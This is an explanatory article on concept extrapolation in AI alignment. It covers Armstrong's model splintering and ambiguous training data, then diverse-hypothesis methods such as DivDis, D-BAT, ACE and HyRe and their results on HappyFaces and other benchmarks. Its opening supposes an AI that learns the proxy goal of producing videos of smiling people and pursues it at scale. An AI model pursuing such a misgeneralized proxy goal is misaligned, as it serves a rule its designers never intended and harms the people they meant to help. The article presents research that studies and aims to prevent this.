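# Selecting among existing features versus genuine concept extrapolation

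## What it means to extend a value concept to a new situation

Concept extrapolation means taking a concept defined in one setting and extending it to a different one. People do this often, mostly without noticing. A parliament does it on purpose when it amends a law because a new technology has made an old term unclear. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values, study it because engineers mostly teach a system what to aim for by giving it examples, and no set of examples covers everything the system will meet later. They worry most about value concepts, such as "happy", "harm" or "person", which goals and moral judgments depend on. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his frequent co-author Rebecca Gorman have done much of this work.

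### Happy people, or videos of happy people

Armstrong's usual example is an AI that learns from videos. Its engineers give it a high reward for videos of happy people and a lower one for videos of sad people, hoping that it will learn to make people happy. It may learn that goal, but the goal "make videos of happy people" fits the same rewards. A very powerful system with the second goal might fill the universe with videos of smiling people without helping anyone.

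A feature is a property of a situation that a model can represent and use in a judgment, such as a facial expression or the fact that the scene is a recording. A label is the answer that engineers attach to a training example. In the design that *Reward splintering for AI design* describes, the label is the reward for that situation. A hypothesis is a candidate rule for what the labels or rewards meant. When several hypotheses fit the labelled examples equally well, the data are ambiguous (the usual term in machine-learning papers is "underspecified").

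In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), Daniel Filan's interview podcast on AI alignment, Armstrong said that the hypothesis about videos will always explain the training data best because it fits them perfectly. He placed the hypothesis about real people below it but above arbitrary alternatives. Any good model of the world will include the people whose moods lie behind the footage, so a system with such a model can connect the data to them far more easily than to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. Armstrong called this a strong belief and said he had not proven it. If he is right, the hypothesis that the engineers wanted ranks near the top but not first, and a learner that keeps only its best-fitting rule will discard it.

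Most learners do keep only one rule. Which one depends on their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data, and this bias often favours simple features. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, describe a classifier that has to tell wolves from foxes, where every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass. The classifier can label every image correctly by telling white from green, so it may learn only that and then misclassify a fox on snow. They also mention a real medical system that appeared to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting chest drains, which are used to treat them, so it had learned to identify patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

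### Why concepts splinter

The word "happy" works well in ordinary life because happiness usually occurs together with many other features. Armstrong's list for a happy person includes friends, health, interesting thoughts and some freedom of action, as well as features people rarely think to mention, such as continuity of experience and a carbon-based body. Someone could probably be happy without a carbon-based body, but it is much less clear whether someone could be happy without continuity of experience. Armstrong thinks this question has no existing answer to discover, so people would have to choose which parts of the old concept to keep.

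Armstrong describes what goes wrong in such cases using the idea of a world model, which consists of the features a system uses to describe the world and its beliefs about how they relate. For a gas in a room, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, and the beliefs would be the ideal gas law. He calls it model splintering when, as he put it on AXRP, "the features or the concepts on which you built your goals" break down.

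Franklin and colleagues illustrate this with death. Before the 20th century, they write, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always came with it. Then medicine advanced, and a person whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The usual definition is now brain death, and it would have to change again if somebody learned to rebuild brains.

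In that example the world changed. A concept can also splinter because an observer learns more about an unchanged world. Physicists who went from Newton to relativity had to work out what "mass" and "energy" now meant. An AI system could run into either problem, by meeting new kinds of things or by acquiring a better description of the old ones in which its goal no longer has an obvious place.

Franklin and colleagues define concept extrapolation as carrying a concept into changed conditions while losing as little of its meaning as possible. They call it value extrapolation when the concept is a goal, a preference or something similar. Not every concept needs this care. Armstrong said on AXRP that hardly anyone values blockchains for their own sake, so an AI can get "blockchain" slightly wrong without violating anyone's values. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026)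 calls the skill he wants AI systems to have "value generalisation".

The definition leaves much open, because a concept's meaning is in doubt once its features have separated. Sometimes there is only one sensible extension, as with energy. "Temperature" has at least two, the physicist's quantity, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the felt heat and cold that neuroscience studies. Both developed from the everyday concept people use when they say that it's hot today. Honour has split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and a right to precedence, among others, though most people in an honour culture would have insisted that it was one thing.

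Franklin and colleagues go further and claim that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features and not to anything fundamental. A philosopher who thinks that "water" refers to a particular chemical substance, whatever it looks like, would reject this. The practical worry doesn't depend on their claim, though, since a system that learns from examples can use only the correlations in those examples.

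It is hard to avoid this trouble by writing a better definition in advance. Philosophers have been trying to define "human" since Plato allegedly offered "featherless biped" and Diogenes produced a plucked chicken as a counterexample. Armstrong's alternative is to point at all the humans now alive, tell the AI that these are humans, and have it extend the concept from there. This requires no definition, but extending the concept is much harder in some new cases than in others.

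### Three kinds of new case

Some new cases only combine known features in a new way. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, made a set of images called HappyFaces to test how well image classifiers handle such cases. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* explains that each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every non-smiling face carries the word SAD. A rule based on the expression and a rule based on the text both fit these images perfectly, but they give different labels to a smiling face marked SAD. Smiles and the word SAD both appear in the labelled images, so the classifier only has to learn that they can occur together. A person can then tell it which rule the labels were about.

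In other cases, a known feature has a value outside the range seen before. For example, an AI that has prescribed medicine only to adults may have to prescribe it to a one-year-old. The AI has seen adults of many ages, so age is a familiar feature, but it has no evidence about what dose is safe for a child that young.

Most cases of this sort are harmless, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, which almost every day is longer than it has ever been. It is logically possible for a person to want a healthy bank balance until the chain reaches a certain length, and then to want the opposite. Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens constantly. He thought an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at one, because human values don't generally flip for no reason and people would say,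 if asked, that they don't want theirs to. Filan repeatedly asked how a programmer would write that down, and Armstrong's answers came back to a preference for some extrapolations over others, fixed before the new case arrives. So even a case that everybody finds trivial requires some knowledge of what people care about, which the training examples alone don't provide.

Unprecedented situations differ from all earlier cases in a feature that never varied in those cases or that the system does not represent. If engineers train an AI to tell happy humans from sad ones, every example will be human, so the labels give the AI no reason to avoid replacing people with cheerful humanoid robots. The feature may also be missing from the AI's world model. A model that sorts everything into humans, animals and machines has no category for a computer copy of a human mind.

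Armstrong's favourite example is a humanoid race genetically engineered to strongly want to be slaves but not to enjoy it. Fiction has milder versions, such as the animal in Douglas Adams's comic science fiction that wants diners to eat it. With Armstrong's slaves, the familiar objections to slavery no longer all support the same conclusion. Freeing them would frustrate what they want, but leaving them enslaved can't be defended on the ground that they are happy. Somebody also designed their desire to be slaves before they were born. No slaveholder in history could do that, so the conclusions people have drawn from real slavery don't settle how much this matters.

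A few judgments survive. People are still clear that they don't want to be slaves themselves, and Armstrong sees no point in freeing a race of willing slaves. The longer-term questions are murkier, such as whether anyone should change the slaves' desires by force so that they stop wanting to be slaves, and whether slow manipulation would be any better. Armstrong's provisional rule is to stay out of such situations by default, which here means not creating the slaves. That seems wise, but it doesn't help someone who already has them.

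One could reply that wanting and enjoying are both familiar features, so the engineered slaves are just another new combination, like the smiling face marked SAD. Whether that reply is enough is a central point of dispute. The cases clearly differ in one way, because the person who labelled the faces knows what the labels were for, while nobody yet knows the right answer about the slaves.

Armstrong makes a related distinction between unexpected outcomes and moral surprises in *Beyond the human training distribution*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs a company. The AI sends the share price to zero and finds another way of giving value to the shareholders. Armstrong calls this unexpected but not a moral surprise, since people can still try to work out what the shareholders gained. The scenario also includes teddies grown from human brain tissue. These make Armstrong uncomfortable,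 and he would want to know more about whether they can suffer. He says he could approve or disapprove of what the AI did, depending on the circumstances. More feedback from him would not help the AI much at that point, because he hasn't made up his mind.

### One continuum or two problems

Do methods that handle new combinations of known features make progress on unprecedented situations? If they don't, what would?

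On AXRP, Armstrong placed all these cases on one continuum with no sharp boundary. At one end is a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are changes in basic physics and other changes of ontology (the kinds of thing a world model includes). In extreme cases, it can be unclear what should become of an old concept. He wants a single framework for the whole range, and he expects work at the easy end to help at the hard end, partly because he thinks producing the right hypothesis is harder than choosing it.

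Critics argue that a method that separates a smile from a printed word has only sorted features already in the data, and that the engineered slaves call for something else. Filan raised a milder doubt when he asked whether anyone would learn much from work on happy faces about extending a concept like legal equality. Armstrong left the question open, calling it practical rather than theoretical, and said that Aligned AI had begun with images because they were the easiest place to start.

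## How diverse-hypothesis methods generate and choose candidates

A diverse-hypothesis method trains several hypotheses that fit the same labelled examples but give different answers on other data, then selects one or combines them. Most of these methods come from ordinary machine-learning research on building image classifiers that still work when conditions change. AI alignment researchers had described the underlying idea earlier.

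### Asking which rule was meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, wrote about "inductive ambiguity" on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He starts with an old fable about engineers who trained a neural network to detect enemy tanks in a forest. All their photographs of tanks were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A person looking at the same photographs might have noticed that tanks, sunshine and brightness each distinguished the two sets, and asked which one the engineers meant.

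An inductive ambiguity is a case where more than one fairly simple concept fits the data. Yudkowsky wants the learner to notice the ambiguity and check with the user, even if one concept is much simpler than the others, because the data don't show which concept the user means.

This differs from asking about borderline cases. Computer scientists have long studied learners that find a concept's boundary using as few human-labeled examples as possible. In the fable, such a learner would probably start with brightness, the simplest concept, and show the user random patterns of middling brightness. The confused user would answer "not tanks" each time. The learner would conclude that only quite sunny pictures count, without ever querying the user about tanks.

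Newer methods can fail in a similar way. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) examines learners that request labels for the examples they are least certain about. If a model has learned a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label in training but not elsewhere, it will be confidently wrong about the examples that would expose the mistake, so it won't request labels for them.

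Yudkowsky had only rough ideas for an algorithm. One was to block the concept the learner has already found and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same examples. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably understand the situation and predict what a human would say about the two ways of classifying a new image. He thought the harder question was whether the system would be motivated to ask. Ordinary image classifiers can't reason this way, so their designers have to build the search for other rules into training.

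### Training heads to differ

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built such a search into an algorithm called DivDis. Their running example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In the labelled photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both get every label right. Correctly labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert would show which rule was meant.

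DivDis also needs unlabelled data, which here means photographs from the new setting that come without labels. Some of them show cows on sand or camels on grass. The algorithm trains a single neural network on both collections. Most of the network is a shared backbone, which turns an image into features. On top of it sit several heads, which are small output layers that each give their own answer, so each head is one hypothesis. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

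$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is head number $i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are numbers that set how much the second and third terms count.

$L_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classifiers. It is low when a head gives high probability to the correct label of each labelled photograph, so minimizing it trains every head to fit the labels.

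$L_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled photographs, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Its definition is

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer of head $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares how often each pair of answers actually occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were statistically independent. If they are independent, the result is zero.

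The regulariser $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps training away from useless solutions. It equals $D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y))$, where $p(\hat{y}_i)$ is the distribution of "cow" and "camel" among a head's predictions on the unlabelled photographs and $p(y)$ is the distribution the engineers expect, such as that in the labelled data. Without this term, a head could classify the labelled photographs correctly and predict "camel" for every unlabelled one. Because a constant prediction gives no information about another head's predictions, the mutual information would be zero even though the head had learned nothing new.

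Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features. If one head goes by the background and another gives the opposite answer on every unlabelled photograph, they always disagree but still use the same feature. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the mutual information between these two heads is one bit, which is the maximum and the same as for two identical heads. A head that goes by the animal agrees with the background head on half of the photographs, and its answers do not help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. The loss therefore penalises both the copy and the exact opposite, and favours the head that uses a different feature.

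### How many rules fit

Lee and colleagues also define what the heads are supposed to cover. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that the learner could represent, and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the expected loss of a function $f$ on data from the source $p$ of the labelled examples. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the set of near-optimal functions is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

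This set contains the animal rule, the background rule and a huge number of others. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help choose among them, since they all give nearly the same answers on those photographs.

Lee and colleagues make the set manageable by using the unlabelled examples $\mathcal{D} = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ to divide it into classes. Two functions $f$ and $g$ belong to the same class if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$. So if two rules differ only on cows in snow, and no unlabelled photograph shows a cow in snow, DivDis counts them as one rule. With two possible labels there are at most $2^n$ classes, which is finite but still far too many to handle for a thousand photographs.

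DivDis usually has two heads, and its diversity requirement can't guarantee that either will learn a sensible rule, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. For 1,000 unlabelled examples with two possible labels, their result allows 1,999 hypotheses of which any two agree on at most half of the examples, while none is more accurate than a coin toss. When a small number of heads does include a good rule, the network's inductive bias must be a large part of the reason.

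Their experiments on two image datasets support this. They ran diverse-hypothesis methods with different network architectures and different kinds of pretraining (earlier training on other data). Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the best choice for one dataset wasn't the best for the other. Increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five did not make up for this drop. This is disappointing because having more candidates is supposed to be the methods' main advantage.

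### Choosing a head

To find which of the differing heads matches the intended rule, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by the total distance between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, and a person labels the few at the top. DivDis then selects the head that classifies the most of these correctly. In the cow example, they would be cows on sand and camels on grass, the kind of case that Yudkowsky's tank learner never queried.

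Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but one was enough on a task that paired a small image of a digit with one of a vehicle. They also tried labelling randomly chosen examples. This lets people label the examples before training, but it wastes effort on examples where the heads agree, and it took up to 32 labels on the same task.

For random labels they give a formula for how many suffice to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

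$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 labels. With a gap of 10 points it comes to 877, although choosing wrongly then matters much less.

A person can sometimes choose between heads without labeling any images. Grad-CAM highlights the part of an image that most affects a head's answer. On the paired images, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, even when both gave the same answer. Someone who knows that the task is about vehicles can choose the right head from these highlights. All of these options require a person to know the right answer, or at least the right feature.

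### Results on planted and natural shortcuts

The most striking results come from data in which two features always go together, as in the labelled HappyFaces images. Waterbirds is a standard test made by pasting pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed the birds on mismatched backgrounds from the labelled data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly, and left all four combinations of bird and background in the unlabelled data. They then measured accuracy on the combination each classifier handled worst.

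DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks trained independently on the labelled pictures and 7.0% for a single ordinary network. Adding the DivDis selection step to the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%. Labels for the informative cases barely helped there because neither network had learned the right rule.

DivDis also needed few labels. With four labelled pictures from the new setting, it beat two other methods that each used 128, both on Waterbirds and on a similarly altered version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One of these methods added the labelled pictures to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain only the last layer of an ordinary network. The comparison isn't entirely even, because DivDis had also trained on many unlabelled pictures from the new setting, but such pictures are often much cheaper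 than labels.

Camelyon17 is a dataset of lymph-node tissue images for testing tumour detection in images from a new hospital. It has 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones, with no deliberately added shortcut. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. This result is better evidence of practical value than the Waterbirds result, but weaker evidence of which features the heads used.

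The DivDis test on chest X-rays came closer to that question. The task was to detect collapsed lungs, but classifiers tend to detect chest drains instead. The score was the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without drains and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with drains. One would expect this pattern if the chosen head depended more on the lungs and less on the drain, but the improvement is small.

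DivDis did badly on the standard version of CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour and gender is the misleading feature. The two features aren't perfectly correlated, so the labelled data contain some counterexamples. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while JTT, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong, scored 81.1%. But JTT needed annotations of each photograph's group to tune its settings. Without them it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. So DivDis is easier to tune, but a method that makes good use of counterexamples can easily beat it when they exist.

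DivDis scored between 67.1% and 85.6% on four altered versions of CelebA in which two features always occurred together. Those versions use other pairs of features, such as lipstick and an open mouth, so the higher scores don't show that DivDis does better on this harder kind of ambiguity.

### Two other ways to enforce diversity

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed D-BAT, which rewards the plain disagreement that DivDis avoids. It trains separate networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first learns from the labelled data in the usual way. The second has to fit the same labels, and on each unlabelled example $x$ it incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first:

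$$A_x = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

Here $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each answer were sampled from that network's probabilities. If both networks give "cow" a probability of 90%, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives "camel" 90% instead, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. Training with this penalty comes close to Yudkowsky's suggestion of blocking the first concept and trying to learn another.

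Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case. If colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the labelled data, the first network uses only colour, and the unlabelled data include cases where colour and shape predict different labels, the best second network uses only shape. In an experiment with coloured digits, an ordinary network learned the colours and had 12.3% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, compared with 90.2% for D-BAT. On Camelyon17, D-BAT improved a single network's accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different one. On photographs of household and office objects, the gain was less than one point and within the noise.

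Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. If every cow in the unlabelled photographs stands on sand and every camel on grass, the animal rule and the background rule always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is at its maximum. DivDis, which minimises mutual information, would then avoid the pair of rules it ought to find. Benoit and colleagues showed that the best loss depends on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled examples in which the two features predict different labels. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%.

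D-BAT's second network can also satisfy the loss without learning a new feature. If the unlabelled images look noticeably different from the labelled ones, it can learn to tell the two sets apart, use the old feature on labelled images, and reverse its predictions on the rest. Large networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason the best penalty weight varied from 1 down to a millionth between experiments.

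An earlier method needs no unlabelled data. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare the input gradients of two models, which show how much each model's top score changes when each part of its input changes slightly. These gradients indicate which features a model depends on. For a pair of models $g_1$ and $g_2$, the training loss includes the penalty

$$\delta = \nabla_h g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(h)$$

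at every labelled example, where $h$ is the example as the shared part of the network represents it. The penalty is large when both models respond in the same way to the same parts of the input. All the models have to give the correct answer at the labelled examples, but since their answers change in different directions from there, they drift apart on images further away.

Teney and colleagues stress that labelled data of this kind can't show which model is right. They leave that choice to a later stage, which might use a few labelled examples from the new setting or an expert who inspects the models. They tested their method on collages of four images (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object or animal), each of which predicted the label. In every run, 32 ordinary networks all used the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only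 another part of the collage predicted the label.

With the gradient penalty and 16 models, the best model for each of the harder parts reached 72.1% on house numbers, 64.6% on clothing and 58.4% on photographs. DivDis with four heads got 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. The gradient method was less robust, however. When Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the collages, their implementation of it found only the digits. They think this is probably because a method based on input gradients is sensitive to the size of the input. Pagliardini and colleagues also had little success with it in their tests on pairs of digits. Their explanation is that two networks can have very different gradients and still encode the same information.

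### Later algorithms

Researchers have since tried to apply these methods to larger models and to remove some of their requirements. For example, *CoinRun* (2023) describes Aligned AI's ACE, which produces two candidate reward functions for a video game from new levels that have no rewards.

Scale was a serious problem for DivDis and D-BAT. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Ensembles of five models hardly became diverse, and on slightly corrupted photographs the five gave an average of 1.04 different answers per photograph. On a set of especially difficult photographs, averaging the models' predictions gave 36.3% accuracy with DivDis and 37.8% with D-BAT, compared with 37.9% for a single ordinary model.

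Their own method doesn't need unlabelled data. It encourages models to disagree on the training examples that the ensemble currently finds hardest, and it saves computation by comparing one random pair of models at a time and training only the last two layers. It reached 43.0% on the difficult photographs with five models and 50.6% with fifty. The original plan was for models to agree on familiar cases, but they don't always do so. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted photographs, the five models gave five different answers even on ordinary ones.

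*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a diversity loss that beats ordinary ensembles on larger image classifiers but didn't appear to help language models, despite many variations. Because disagreement is hard to optimise directly, some methods train with a surrogate loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimising some earlier surrogates doesn't necessarily maximise disagreement. The paper places D-BAT in the same family of methods and proposes a replacement loss.

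Some recent algorithms use disagreement between hypotheses to detect outliers and never choose one of the hypotheses. In *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), several heads learn different biases about unlabelled data, and an example on which they disagree is treated as a likely outlier outside the known categories. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to aerial and satellite images. It blurs about 30% of the training images, trains the heads to agree on the clear ones and rewards them for disagreeing on the blurred ones. Detecting outliers this way would be useful for a system that should stop and ask, but it doesn't identify the right answer.

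Teney and Abbasnejad returned to the subject with Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, without labels, usually by making its predictions on the new data more confident. They found that this process is also ambiguous. Five runs of an existing method on blurred photographs reached almost the same confidence but ranged in accuracy from 32.9% to 45.1%.

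Their solution is to adapt several copies of a small part of the network, add a diversity term that makes the copies differ, and average their answers. In a test where the model adapts to one image at a time, average accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9% for one architecture. For another it rose from 60.6% to 63.4%, but copies without any diversity term had already reached 62.2%, so more than half of that gain came from having several copies. Across their tests the gains were about 1 to 4 points. Overall, penalising similar gradients, as in the 2021 method, stabilised the adaptation most effectively.

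The successor closest to value learning is HyRe, introduced in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). It works on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by what people prefer. The data for these models come from many people with conflicting preferences, and different heads can capture different readings of the data. HyRe attaches 100 heads to a reward model with two billion parameters, which makes the model only 0.03% larger. It adds a fixed random network to each head's output, which is usually enough to keep the heads different without a diversity loss.

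HyRe then asks a user for a few labelled comparisons and gives each head a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the number of comparisons that head $k$ gets wrong. A head with no mistakes counts about 20 times as much as a head with three. This is gentler than the DivDis rule of keeping only the winner, and it lets the final answer lie somewhere between the heads.

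On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled example per type of data, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights for the heads would have scored 93.1%, but finding them requires the test answers, and a handful of labels was not enough to identify them.

In another test, weighting the heads towards harmless answers raised accuracy on that preference from 50.9% to 57.7%, whereas retraining the model on the same preference gave 73.3%. Reweighting can only combine what the heads have already learned. On four other datasets, where the data had changed and not just people's preferences, HyRe did no better than a plain average of the heads. Lee and colleagues suspect that no weighting of their heads could have produced the right behaviour.

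## The objection: the methods sort features the data already separate

On some datasets, HyRe may have had no good candidate hypotheses to work with. The objection to diverse-hypothesis methods is that none of them would have good candidates in unprecedented situations.

Such a method can produce the right rule only if the network can represent the feature that the rule uses. The unlabelled data must also include cases where that feature and the ones that used to accompany it don't occur together, and somebody must know which of the resulting rules is right. A smiling face marked SAD meets all three conditions, but an unprecedented situation may meet none. If so, getting better at cases like the smiling face might never help with unprecedented situations.

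### Four clusters of faces

Aligned AI published HappyFaces in 2022 as a public challenge. In the labelled images, expression and text always match. The unlabelled set has all four combinations of expression and text, and the validation set has equal numbers of each. Aligned AI withheld a similar test set. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows.

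*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* calls the conflicting images "cross type", and the mix rate is their share of the unlabelled set. An algorithm is more impressive if it needs fewer of them, so one measure is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the test images correctly. The other is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own then-unpublished method. It reported that the best results so far were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 for the average.

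An algorithm can reach 0.75 almost by chance, so those scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the validation images are cross-type. If both classifiers read the text, the text classifier is always right and the expression classifier is right half the time, which averages 0.75. Two classifiers that get the matching images right and guess on the rest also average 0.75. If an algorithm makes no mistakes on matching images, a score of 0.925 means 85% accuracy on the cross-type images, and 0.903 means about 81%.

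Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, commented that the task didn't look to him like a problem about unfamiliar data any more. It reminded him of clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items. He described a naive solution:

1. Sort the unlabelled images into four clusters.
2. Find the two clusters that also appear in the labelled data. Call them A, where most labels are "happy", and B, where most are "sad". The other two, C and D, contain the conflicting images.
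3. Build one classifier that counts A and C as happy and B and D as sad, and another that counts A and D as happy and B and C as sad.

One of these is the expression rule and the other is the text rule. No step requires any idea of what happiness is or why anyone cares about it.

Holtman didn't expect this version to win the challenge, because its first step ignores what the labelled images reveal about A and B, which a more specialised algorithm could use. He added that if clustering did badly, this might be a sign that two classifiers weren't enough to prepare for every way a model could splinter.

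If the aim is to cover every rule that fits, two rules are too few even here. The labels settle A and B, but C and D can each count as happy or sad, so there are four possible rules. Of the two that Holtman left out, one calls an image happy if either the face or the text is happy. The other requires both, and a cautious engineer might well want that one. With three features that always go together in training, there are eight combinations and the labels cover two of them, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ rules. So a method that has found all the clusters still needs a basis for proposing only a few of these rules. DivDis relies partly on the engineers' estimate of how common each answer should be. If they expect half of the answers to be "happy", this counts against both of the rules that Holtman left out.

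Aligned AI's later work gives Holtman's comparison some support. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train two heads to disagree more confidently about the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most. This pushes the boundary between a head's two answers into regions with few examples. They assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions, an assumption much like the one behind clustering. In a simple test with points on a square, they replace the evenly spread points of the original DivDis test with four tight groups, one in each quarter.

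Commenters also discussed a hackathon based on HappyFaces. (EffiSciences, a French organisation, announced such a hackathon in January 2023, with "old" or "young" written across the faces.) One asked how to stop people from cropping the images to train one classifier on the face and the other on the text. The reply was to ask them not to cheat, because cropping would use their own implicit knowledge of what the features are. Holtman agreed that this would be cheating in a benchmark for general abilities, but said that if he were buying an alignment solution from a startup, he would prefer one that encoded a lot of knowledge about the problem, as is normal in safety engineering.

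Aligned AI replied that it had intended the dataset as a toy model for monitoring deployed systems. Engineers who know the domain would train and monitor the main model, and the tool would help them detect and correct unexpected splintering. Holtman called this a good framing. This aim is much more modest than extending a value concept, since the engineers supply most of the understanding.

### How much the right rules have in common

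The mix rate determines how much an algorithm can learn from the unlabelled images. Suppose that half of the faces smile, half of the images say HAPPY, and the two kinds of conflict are equally common. At mix rate $m$, each matching combination makes up $(1-m)/2$ of the images and each conflicting one makes up $m/2$. The mutual information between the expression rule and the text rule is then

$$I = 1 - H(m), \qquad H(m) = -m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

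Here $H$ is the binary entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain one is about whether an image is cross type.

| Mix rate | Conflicting images per 1,000 | Information the two right rules share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 bits |
| 30% | 300 | 0.12 bits |
| 10% | 100 | 0.53 bits |
| 1% | 10 | 0.92 bits |
| 0% | 0 | 1 bit |

DivDis trains its heads to minimize this quantity. When the two right rules conflict on 50% of images, their value is already zero. When they conflict on 10%, it isn't, and two heads with balanced answers can reach zero only by disagreeing on 500 of every 1,000 images, although the right rules conflict on 100. At least 400 of those disagreements would be on images where the expression and the text match, so one of the heads would be wrong on each of them. Fitting the labelled data counteracts this, but the diversity term still pushes the heads away from the right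 rules.

Daniels and colleagues proved that, for balanced features, the right pair of rules minimises DivDis's diversity loss only when the mix rate is 50%, and D-BAT's only when it is 100%. In their own algorithm, ACE, engineers set a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 images and a bound of 10%, ACE selects the 50 images most likely to show each kind of conflict and trains the heads to disagree on those. The right pair then has the lowest possible loss as long as the bound is no higher than the true rate.

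They tested this on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly at lower ones. So engineers need a rough idea of how often features conflict before anyone has identified them. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate by raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse. This worked very well on artificial image datasets and moderately well on more realistic ones, but they had used the true answers to set the threshold for "clearly worse".

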